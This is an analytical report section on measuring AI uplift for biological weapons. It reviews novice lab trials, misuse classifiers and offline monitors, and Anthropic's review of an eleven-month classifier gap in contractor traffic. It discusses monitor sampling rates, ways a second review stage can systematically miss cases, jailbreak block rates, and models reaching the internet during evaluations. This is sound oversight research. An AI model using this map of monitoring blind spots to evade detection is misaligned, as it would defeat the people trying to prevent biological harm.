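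Recent tests suggest that experts still supply much of the judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave AI agents only what the scientists had known at the time, and asked them to choose the next experiment. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A company developed the benchmark, each agent tried each task only once, and an agent could lose marks for a sensible experiment that the laboratory happened not to choose. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which uses simulated versions of real laboratories, nevertheless supports the general finding. The strongest model it tested averaged below 50 out of 100 at designing its own experiments.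 Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting an explanation without running a test that could have ruled it out.

These results are directly relevant to CB-2 because that threshold now depends on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. An expert who succeeds with a model may have been providing the one-sentence hints. The results are less reassuring about a hostile team that already includes such an expert, who could also provide the hints.

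Whether skills transfer from legitimate research to a weapons programme depends on the stage of the project. Reading sequence data, planning an experiment and working out why it failed are much the same in a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme. But a weapons project also has to get materials without attracting attention and turn a laboratory result into something usable, and legitimate research offers little evidence about either. A model that is too unreliable for drug development might still be good enough for a hostile group, which doesn't have to satisfy reviewers or regulators. But the group can't ask a supplier or a friendly professor for help when something goes wrong.

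The difficulty of laboratory work limits the benefit of better advice. Suppose a beginner has a 50% chance of making a workable plan and a 2% chance of carrying it out in the laboratory, so a 1% chance of success overall. A model that guaranteed a workable plan but did nothing for the laboratory work would only double the chance of success, to 2%. Many scientists describe a similar limit in their own work. In the survey that Hall describes, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The respondents came from online panels, which may have overrepresented frequent AI users.

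Automation could loosen this limit. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity tests for AI agents, an OpenAI model wrote and ran a protocol that assembled DNA on a liquid-handling robot. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford whom Hall interviewed, says laboratories can automate only a fairly limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. The equipment can also be extremely expensive.

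### Ranking the evidence

For estimating uplift, the best evidence compares people who have the model with similar people who do not. That gives the following order, from strongest to weakest:

| Kind of evidence | Comparison without the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | A control group | Slow, so the models are out of date when results appear |
| Measured project outcomes | An earlier record, at best | Other things improve at the same time |
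| Logged usage, analysed in aggregate | None | Records requests, seldom results |
| Expert interviews | What the expert thinks would have happened | Depends on memory and opinion |
| Self-reported time savings | The user's guess | People misjudge how much a tool helped |

The order would be different for other purposes. Interviews are often the only way to learn which ideas came from a person and which from the model, and logs are best for tracking changes from month to month.

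Survey results can also understate how much models help in the wet lab, where people handle physical samples. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* cites a spring 2026 Pistoia Alliance survey of 300 industry leaders in which just 1% saw AI delivering value in the wet lab, while 54% chose regulatory submissions and reporting, 21% research analysis and 13% automated workflows and experiments. The figures add up to 89%, so each person probably named only the area of greatest value. If so, the other 99% may have seen some value in the wet lab as well, and the 1% figure is not strong evidence that models do not help there.

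### Laboratory trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, which produced the 1.42 figure that did not greatly worry Mowshowitz. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked alone in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers.

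Using harmless materials, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They got goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

Four of the participants with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. More of the model users succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but this was one of several comparisons, which makes it weaker evidence.

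Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and a lower chance of success, but the estimated probability of a benefit was 85.5%. Participants with AI also got further before they stopped, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

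The main result is weak evidence against a moderate effect. Using the completion rate of the group without models, Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If the trial had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.64 / 0.95, or 0.67, for a doubling compared with no effect, and 0.28 for a tripling. A developer should therefore become much more doubtful that mid-2025 models tripled novices' odds of finishing, but only slightly more doubtful that they doubled them.

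Compounding the 1.4 figure across tasks would overstate the measured benefit. If three tasks each became 1.42 times likelier to succeed, independently, the chance of completing all three would be 2.9 times as high, but the pooled model's estimate for the core sequence was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, which most people managed without AI, while assembling DNA and producing the virus largely determined who finished. The trial also left out getting materials and setting up a laboratory, so a developer can use these numbers to revise only the part of p that concerns laboratory skill.

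Participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether the models helped. Between the second and eighth weeks, model users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Experts' predictions were little better. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. Hong and colleagues report the forecasts as 12% of participants completing the core sequence without models and 27% with them.

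In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) challenge many readers' conclusion that the trial proved tacit knowledge was the main obstacle. With colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, they read the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. In the DNA assembly task, 56 of the 77 model users had requested the correct materials but only 12 succeeded, which seemed to indicate poor hands-on skill. But the notebooks showed that many people had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces with a method that could have worked.

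Counting only the 29 people who chose correctly, the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). If correct advice had given all 60 people who requested materials the same chance, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the 29 may also have been more careful workers. Even so, wrong advice from the models explains part of the low success rate, and better models can fix that problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, and that the older models did much worse on badly written questions.

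Smaller laboratory trials add little evidence. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four people in the model group had succeeded. The paper reports three successes in the internet-only group, but its account of the separate attempts adds up to two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which would tend to hide any difference between the groups.

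Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an even smaller laboratory pilot from 2024, with eight people. The pilot found no uplift, but everyone, including the people without a model, did surprisingly well at the fairly basic tasks. A model can't help much with a task that most people can already do, so the pilot was better evidence about tacit knowledge than about uplift.

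Trials of planning and computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. In Anthropic's planning trials, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude with its safeguards removed scored much higher than those who had only the internet, and their plans contained far fewer critical failures. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices attempted computer-based biology tasks, and those with models were about four times as accurate as those without. The mid-2025 models evidently helped much more with work done at a keyboard, but these trials did not measure people's chance of making anything.

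Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models give better advice, which makes a larger effect plausible, but they analysed old conversations rather than running a new trial. A developer revising its estimate for a current model should widen the interval from Hong and colleagues, mostly upwards.

### What project results and discoveries show

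Measured results from real projects are more recent than most trials and involve the skilled teams that matter for CB-2, but their comparisons are weak. In a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed experiments to lower the cost of making a test protein without living cells, and a robotic laboratory ran them and returned the data. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* reports that the system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in six rounds. The cost fell to $422 a gram, 40% below the $698 that a university team had reported in 2025.

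GPT-5 was responsible for only part of this improvement. In an interview for *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty said that people had chosen the problem, the objective and the limits of the experiments. Performance improved most when the team gave GPT-5 the internet, a computer and data analysis tools, but the team switched to better DNA and cell extract at the same time. To isolate the model's share, someone would have to repeat the project with the new materials and another method of choosing experiments. The project does show that a model can design and interpret thousands of useful experiments when experts set the goal and robots do the handling.

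A disputed discovery from September 2026 shows how much an account of a model's success can depend on who gives it. Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours and picked out 20 enzymes for a closer look. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside two genes, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic said its researchers had only given initial instructions and done the laboratory experiments, and that the search would have taken an expert weeks or months.

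Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the system for four years. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says that more than a year earlier they had found the pattern that Anthropic presented as Claude's key contribution. They had not published it, but they had used Claude regularly for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. Mestre worried that later models had been trained on this information. Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. It also said it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established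 evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

If Anthropic is right about the training data, Claude found the pattern independently, which is evidence that it can choose promising leads. But people had already found the pattern, so the case does not show that Claude can reach results that experts can't. If Mestre's fear is justified, part of the discovery was recall, and the evidence for independent judgement is weaker. Either way, nobody yet knows what the CRISPR-like system does. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes a geneticist who calls the results "very interesting" but says they do not demonstrate gene editing.

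The Copenhagen case best supports the claim that Claude saved a large amount of time on one stage of research, though Anthropic's own estimate is the only measure of how much. The group's four years cannot be compared with Claude's 21 hours, because those years covered much more than one database search and the group was using Claude itself for three of them. A developer should raise its estimate of how quickly a skilled team could search for leads and, by much less, its estimate of what such a team could newly accomplish.

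### Learning from usage without reading it

A developer's logs cover far more researchers than any trial, but they contain private conversations and unpublished work. The developer can study them in bulk with a privacy-preserving system such as Anthropic's Clio. In Clio, a language model first summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups the summaries by similarity, and a model gives each group a title and description. Clio discards groups that come from too few people, so analysts see topics and their sizes instead of individual conversations.

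In biology and chemistry, this kind of analysis could show what share of users want help with writing, data analysis or failed experiments, and how those shares change when a new model comes out. If requests about failed experiments doubled after a release, that would suggest scientists found the new model more useful for lab work, though the release might instead have attracted different users.

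Usage counts alone are hard to interpret. OpenAI (2026) analysed a random sample of anonymised ChatGPT conversations and found that weekly messages on advanced science and mathematics rose by about 47% during 2025, from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million. More researchers, longer conversations or a better model could each produce that rise. The logs do not show whether the experiments people discussed worked, or what those people would have done without ChatGPT.

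It is also difficult to identify which users are scientists. In a November 2025 survey by the software company Sapio Sciences, which R&D World also cites, 45% of 150 bench scientists were using public AI tools through personal accounts. A developer that recognised scientists by their institutional accounts would miss most of that use.

The privacy rules can also hide the users who may matter most for CB-2. If a system hides groups of fewer than 50 users, 30 laboratories doing unusually advanced work will disappear from the results or merge into a broader topic. Lowering the limit would reveal them but also make individual laboratories easier to recognise.

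### Why failures and refusals reassure so little

One success shows that something is possible, but a failure may only mean that the user did not try hard enough. Using the figures above, 60% of novices fail even when the model can supply the hard step, and 95% fail when it can't, so one failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.63. Ten independent failures would be strong evidence that the model can't supply the step, but failures by similar users are rarely independent. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, 40% of the model users never uploaded an image. If a model is most useful when it has images of the experiment, all of those users missed the same help.

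Legitimate users also have good reasons to stop early, since they can ask a colleague, buy a kit or change the project. Someone trying to make a weapon has fewer alternatives and might persist for months. A failure is therefore more informative when it comes from an expert who persisted, with a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33, on the earlier figures. But experts seldom publish their failures with AI, and a failure may come from the physical work rather than the model.

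Safeguards are most likely to stop the research closest to weapons work, so a developer mostly sees its model succeed on safer topics. Researchers who expect a refusal may not even ask. Test results can have the same gap. *ABC-Bench*, for example, leaves refused tasks out of its accuracy figures. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 tasks and completes 64 of the other 80. Its reported score is 80%, but without safeguards it might complete anywhere from 64 to 84 of the 100. If the 20 refused tasks are the most dangerous, the score provides almost no information about the ability that matters most. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by using models without classifiers.

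### Blocked researchers and trusted access

When a classifier blocks a legitimate researcher, the resulting delay is evidence of both the harm the safeguard does to research and the uplift the model would have provided. Both are small if the researcher finds the answer elsewhere within an hour, and large if the project stalls for months. A developer that records only the number of blocked requests cannot distinguish these cases.

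The average time lost to wrongly stopped sessions can mislead. Suppose a classifier wrongly stops 2,000 research sessions in a month. In 1,980 of them the scientist loses ten minutes, for a total of 330 hours, and in the other 20 the scientist abandons a project. The abandoned projects are probably the greater loss, and they deserve the closest study because they may show where the model offered something the scientist couldn't get elsewhere. Some will instead involve harmless topics that the classifier mistook for dangerous ones, which is evidence of a flaw in the safeguard but not evidence about weapons.

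A safeguard that barely slows experts may still be useful, because experts can fall back on colleagues, libraries and experience, while a novice may have nothing comparable. A block that delays a virologist by ten minutes could leave a beginner stuck, which is roughly what a developer worried about CB-1 would want.

Trusted access, which gives verified researchers capabilities withheld from the public, could fill some of these gaps. Anthropic already exempts some users from its classifiers after vetting them manually. Such programs exist to let legitimate work continue, but developers could also use them to measure how much the model helps with tasks that safeguards normally block.

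A developer could measure how much model access helps legitimate research by admitting approved laboratories in random order, with those still waiting as the control group. Each laboratory would register its project and its definition of success in advance, so that failed projects would be counted. It would also record which decisions came from people and which from the model. If access raised the share of projects that reached their goal within six months from 30% to 50%, a trial with 200 laboratories, half of them waiting, would have about an 84% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 laboratories the chance would be about 15%, so several developers might have to combine their trials to learn much.

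The results would apply mainly to CB-2, since people who pass the vetting are likely to be experts with good facilities. These users would also depend on the developer for continued access, which might make them reluctant to report that the model was useless or that it had helped with something alarming. An independent organisation could reduce that pressure by collecting the results. To learn how much the same model helps beginners, a developer would still need another trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, run with current models and finished before they are out of date.

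## How misuse attempts are detected and counted

A developer has to look for misuse attempts in its own traffic, because people who want help with a weapon don't tell it how they have used its model the way scientists often do. It does this in stages, from an automatic block to a published report, and the unit it counts changes across these stages.

### From a blocked message to a published case

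Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the blocking classifiers introduced with Claude Opus 4, which check both users' messages and the model's answers. Anthropic defined prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that might be permissible but are relevant to weapons, then trained the classifiers on example exchanges it generated for each category. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, so a request about chemical weapons would not normally have been counted as a misuse attempt.

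This stage counts blocked messages, and one person can produce many of them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge to break an earlier classifier for chemical weapons. Only four people got answers to all eight test questions, and they needed an average of about 50 hours each. Someone that persistent could add hundreds of blocked messages to a log, while an attacker who gets through on the first try adds none.

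The number of blocks also depends on which queries the developer chooses to block. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries and diverted them to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update that August reduced these diversions by about 85% in testing. A reduction of that size would cut 100,000 diversions a week to 15,000, even if just as many people were looking for weapons.

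Offline monitoring, the review of stored traffic afterward, can find some of the misuse attempts that the blocking classifier let through. The monitors can be slower and more thorough because no user is waiting for an answer, but they can't stop a response before the user receives it. Anthropic uses them to estimate how often people get past the blocking classifiers and how often those classifiers stop legitimate work. The unit counted is usually a conversation or transcript, and the count covers only traffic that the developer has kept.

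Monitors may not check all traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) lists sampling rates for the monitors that check Anthropic's own internal use for misaligned behaviour. Some traffic gets full coverage, some gets 25%, and one broad category gets 0.2%. One flag in the 0.2% sample represents about 500 similar exchanges, while one in the 25% sample represents about four, so adding the raw counts would be meaningless. At 0.2%, if someone has 50 dangerous exchanges, there is only about a 10% chance that any of them are sampled.

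People then read some of the flagged material. In the same internal system, researchers review about 50 cases a week, so they can confirm at most about that many, whether the monitors flag 60 or 6,000. A steady number of confirmed cases may therefore only reflect steady staffing. Reviewers also disagree with each other, and a single conversation about a dangerous virus rarely contains enough information to distinguish vaccine research from weapons work.

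An account investigation looks at everything an account has done and at other accounts that may belong to the same person or group. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because the requests in a weapons project can look harmless one at a time. Investigators count accounts, people or projects. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026) quotes the company's September threat report on a search of 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions. Among these users, whom Anthropic already had reason to watch, it found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science rather than misuse attempts.

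Bans are counted by account, so a person who opens three accounts in turn can add three bans to the total. The total leaves out people whose access the developer only restricts. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Anthropic banned some accounts and limited other suspicious ones to older, weaker models.

A published report includes the cases that the developer chooses to describe. Leong retells one of the five biological cases in the threat report. In May 2026, a classifier flagged a request to draft a grant application for work that would make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. Claude refused, and the user then tried to reach less restricted models. The report lists this as one case, regardless of how many messages and accounts were involved.

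Some cases come to light through outside tips rather than classifier flags, so an estimate based only on flags would leave them out. In April 2026, a tip led Anthropic to contractors who had obtained a credential and were using models beyond their assigned work. The Next Web reports that for about two weeks they could access Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without blocking classifiers for biology.

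The different units can rank the same users in opposite orders. Suppose two people share a weapons project and word their requests carefully, while a toxicology student keeps running into the classifier:

| Unit | Two people with a weapons project | One toxicology student |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 4 | 1 |
| Blocked messages | 6 | 200 |
| Conversations flagged afterwards | 12 | 30 |
| Conversations read by staff | 3 | 1 |
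| Banned accounts | 3 | 0 |
| Published cases | 1 | 0 |

Counting blocked messages makes the student look more than 30 times as active as the weapons project. The developer could truthfully report 206 blocked messages, 42 flagged conversations, three banned accounts or one case. Comparing this developer's bans with another developer's blocks would not show which developer faced more attempts.

### Why most flags are false alarms

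Suppose a model has one million users and ten of them are malicious. A classifier flags 90% of the malicious users (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of everyone else (its false-positive rate). It therefore flags nine malicious users and about 1,000 innocent ones. The positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged users who are malicious, is 9 out of about 1,009, or 0.9%.

A flag from this classifier is still strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.001, or 900. But the prior odds that a given user is malicious are about 1 to 100,000, so a flag raises them only to about 1 to 111.

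Higher sensitivity would barely increase the share of flags that are correct. If the classifier caught all ten malicious users, that share would be 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% instead would raise it to about 8%. Reducing false alarms is the better use of effort for a developer that wants its flags to be more reliable, although one that mainly wants to stop attacks might reasonably focus on sensitivity.

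The total number of flags is also a poor guide to how many malicious users there are. The classifier would produce about 1,001 flags with one malicious user and about 1,009 with ten, but the number of false flags would vary by around 30 in either direction by chance alone. The developer would have to investigate the flagged users to tell these two situations apart.

False-positive rates also need to match the unit being counted. If 0.1% of innocent messages are flagged, each user sends 100 messages and errors fall at random, 9.5% of innocent users will get at least one flag. Among a million innocent users, that is about 95,000 people, compared with 1,000 if the 0.1% rate applied per user. In practice, the errors would cluster among biologists and doctors, so fewer people would get flags but many of them would get several.

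Classifiers look much better in benchmarks, where misuse is common. If half the users in the example were malicious, 99.9% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids the F1 score for this reason, because it combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and so changes with the proportion of harmful cases. The paper instead reports the share of harmful cases that a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless ones. This measure is better, but the 10% limit would be far too loose for a large platform, because it would allow almost 100,000 false alarms among a million users.

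### Published error rates for biological classifiers

In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic gives block rates for the biological classifiers it was about to release. They blocked 100% of the material from an internal uplift trial about planning an attack, 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult virology questions, and 64.6% of WMDP, a public question set that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Each test counted an item as blocked if the classifiers blocked either the question or the model's answer.

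The question sets behind the last two figures leave out the most hazardous material, and Anthropic did not expect or want to block every question, so the figures should not be read as sensitivities of 72% and 65%. The 100% figure is closer to a sensitivity, but it comes from one trial that covered one kind of attack.

Two other tests measured resistance to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's protections. In one, Anthropic applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 test cases, and the classifiers blocked 99.7%. The other used attacks that outsiders had found while competing for rewards. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of these and their predecessor blocked 93.1%, so the share that got through fell by three quarters. Neither test shows how the classifiers would handle a new kind of attack. The 10,000 cases in the first test are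 not independent trials, because they cover only 25 questions.

The report's false-positive figures come from an experiment in retraining classifiers after people discover new attacks. Retraining reduced the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but it also raised the share of questions wrongly blocked in GPQA-bio, a set of graduate-level biology questions, from 17.9% to 21.5%. Few users ask questions like these, so the false-positive rate across all traffic should be much lower. But even at the 17.9% rate, a biologist who asked 20 such questions would have a 98% chance of being blocked at least once if the errors were independent.

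Those figures also show that a safeguard can improve without its flags becoming better evidence of an attack. If every failed attack produces a flag and the only other users are people asking graduate-level biology questions, the likelihood ratio of a flag in favour of an attack was 0.89 / 0.179, or 5.0, before retraining and 0.995 / 0.215, or 4.6, afterwards. A flag therefore became slightly weaker evidence of an attack. The lack of a flag became much stronger evidence of innocence, as its likelihood ratio fell from 0.13 to 0.007.

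A classifier update cut Fable 5's biology diversions by 85%, but calculating an error rate from that figure would require knowing how many harmless queries the classifier stopped beforehand. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful content and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no figure for sensitivity.

A developer can measure the sensitivity of its offline monitors if it knows who some of the attackers are. In 2025 Anthropic planned to run its monitors on the traffic of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. If the monitors flagged 45 of 50 people who had got past the blocking classifiers, estimated sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% interval from about 78% to 97%. That estimate would probably be too high for real attackers, because bounty hunters have no reason to hide from the company that pays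 them.

### What a second review gains and loses

When false alarms outnumber real cases by 100 to 1, developers can send flagged cases through a second, more careful check. If this check keeps 80% of the real cases in the example and 2% of the false ones, about seven malicious users and 20 innocent ones remain, and the share of flags that are real rises from 0.9% to 26%. If staff then read the remaining cases and keep 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones, six or seven malicious users and one innocent one remain, and 87% of the confirmed cases are real.

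But the whole system now catches only 65% of malicious users (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). A developer that confirms six or seven cases should infer that there were about ten. If it used only the first classifier's 90% sensitivity, it would infer about seven.

These invented rates may overstate how well the second check works, because an innocent case that the first classifier got wrong is likely to be a hard one. Mowshowitz discusses tests of a real two-stage system, which monitors Anthropic's internal use for misaligned behaviour. The second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true positives. A cut of that size would leave about five innocent people flagged among the million users. If the second stage also dropped five of the nine malicious users, over 40% of the remaining flags would be correct, but the developer would have missed six of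 the ten malicious users.

Mowshowitz is much less worried about the second stage losing cases at random than about errors that follow a pattern. Suppose each dangerous exchange has a 36% chance of getting a flag that survives both stages. If the errors are independent, someone who has ten such exchanges has a 99% chance of getting at least one surviving flag. But if the second stage always accepts that person's cover story, ten exchanges give no better chance of detection than one. Anthropic expects novices to need dozens of queries over weeks or months to make a weapon, but that helps a developer catch them only if its monitors don't make the same mistake every time.

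### Anthropic's review of contractor traffic

The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's blocking classifiers, from May 2025 to April 2026, shows how these problems combine in a real search. It affected the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people produced some 133 million exchanges there. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even a CB-1 actor. The Next Web reports that a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and the logging of flags. Anthropic therefore had no list of suspicious exchanges to check and had to go back to the raw transcripts.

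Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the contractors' transcripts for harmful biological content. The Next Web says the search covered every message the contractors sent during the period, while ai.rud.is says it covered the transcripts Anthropic had retained. These descriptions are equivalent if Anthropic retained every message. If it did not, some messages could not be reviewed.

Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people test a model by trying to get harmful answers from it. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations had possible dual uses.

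| Source of flagged transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff | Clearly concerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported | Unknown |
| Red-teaming | About 378 | 30 | None among the 30 |
| Other contractor work | 62 | 62 | None |

The finding is most certain for the 62 transcripts from other contractor work. Staff read all of them, so there is no sampling error, and the only doubt is whether they interpreted each conversation correctly.

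For the red-teaming transcripts, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3/30, or 10%, on the share of real misuse. An exact calculation for a pool of 378 gives a limit of 34 transcripts, or 9%. Reading 30 could therefore show that real misuse was not common in this group, but not that it was absent. If one of the 378 had been a real attempt, a random sample of 30 would have missed it 92% of the time. If five had been, the sample would have missed all of them 66% of the time.

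Skipping 348 of the 378 red-teaming cases is a significant weakness, because a malicious contractor would have had the best cover in red-teaming, where requests for dangerous information look normal. The Next Web cites a footnote in which Anthropic says that a threat actor could probably have got hired by one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. If there was only one real attempt, staff would have needed to read 360 of the 378 cases to have a 95% chance of finding it. Anthropic's internal monitoring team reads 50 a week, so at that pace the skipped cases would have taken about seven weeks, which seems a reasonable amount of time to spend closing the largest gap in the review.

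This reading does not show what Claude Sonnet 5 failed to flag. The accounts by The Next Web and ai.rud.is give no estimate of missed cases or of the search's sensitivity (the share of dangerous transcripts it flags), and the conclusion depends heavily on that sensitivity. If the model flags 90% of dangerous transcripts, finding none outside the red-teaming work is consistent, at the 95% level, with at most one being there. If it flags half, there could have been up to four, and if it flags 10%, up to 28. These limits assume that staff would have recognised any dangerous transcript the model flagged and that the model's errors are independent.

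Reading a random sample of the unflagged traffic would put only a loose limit on how much misuse the search missed. Even if staff read 1,000 exchanges and found no misuse, the upper limit would be 0.3%, or 400,000 of the 133 million. Testing the search on transcripts already known to be dangerous would be far more efficient, and Anthropic may have had a suitable set from its red-teaming. If contractors had obtained harmful biological content in 400 red-teaming transcripts and the model flagged 378 of them, its sensitivity would be about 95%. If it flagged 378 out of 4,000, its sensitivity would be about 9%. This estimate would be better than none, but it would be optimistic because real attackers might phrase things less directly than red-teamers.

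Anthropic's first search for incidents in which its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity evaluations missed one because it left out a set of transcripts. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This later search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but limited evidence of its sensitivity, because four successes out of four are consistent, at the 95% level, with a sensitivity as low as 47%. Testing the flagging model would not have revealed the first search's failure, because that model never received the missing transcripts.

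Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the contractor gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it expects novices to need sustained help. But the 50,000 people averaged about 2,660 exchanges each (133 million in total), so one person could have got sustained help through many short conversations. A few dozen questions about a weapon would have been 1% or 2% of an average contractor's traffic. To check for this, Anthropic would need to group the transcripts by person and look for a project that spans several conversations. Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is mentions such a check.

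Even a perfect review would have revealed little about how many people seek help with weapons. At the rate assumed in the earlier example, ten per million users, the expected number among 50,000 contractors is 0.5, and there is a 61% chance that there would be none. Finding none would put the upper limit at 60 per million, six times the assumed rate. Contractors also differ from the public because they are at work and their employer knows who they are. Nobody could have taken the job to exploit a gap that Anthropic itself had not noticed, although some may have realised after starting that nothing was blocking them.

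The review is therefore moderate evidence that this gap caused no harm, but almost no evidence about the rate of attempts. The gap began with the first models that carried the new protections and lasted eleven months. Anthropic concluded that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us" and retroactively raised its rating of the February risk. The existence of the gap is therefore a reason to raise s, the share of assistance that gets through safeguards in the formula for expected harm, even though staff found no misuse in the transcripts they read.

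## What the published misuse cases support

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, is the fullest public account of possible biological misuse. It includes five case studies of working scientists who used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. Anthropic believes no company in any industry had published this kind of evidence before.

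The five cases provide good evidence about whether the researchers wanted to use AI for the work, but not about whether they meant harm, whether the model gave them uplift, or whether the safeguards worked. Anthropic does not assert that any of the researchers intended harm, so it has not shown that any of the five cases was a misuse attempt.

### The five cases

The grant application that a classifier blocked in May 2026 concerned chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. It proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties, in this case the ability to spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work can help vaccine developers or produce a more dangerous virus. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to work at a military research institute. This combination led Anthropic to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked every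 exchange about the application.

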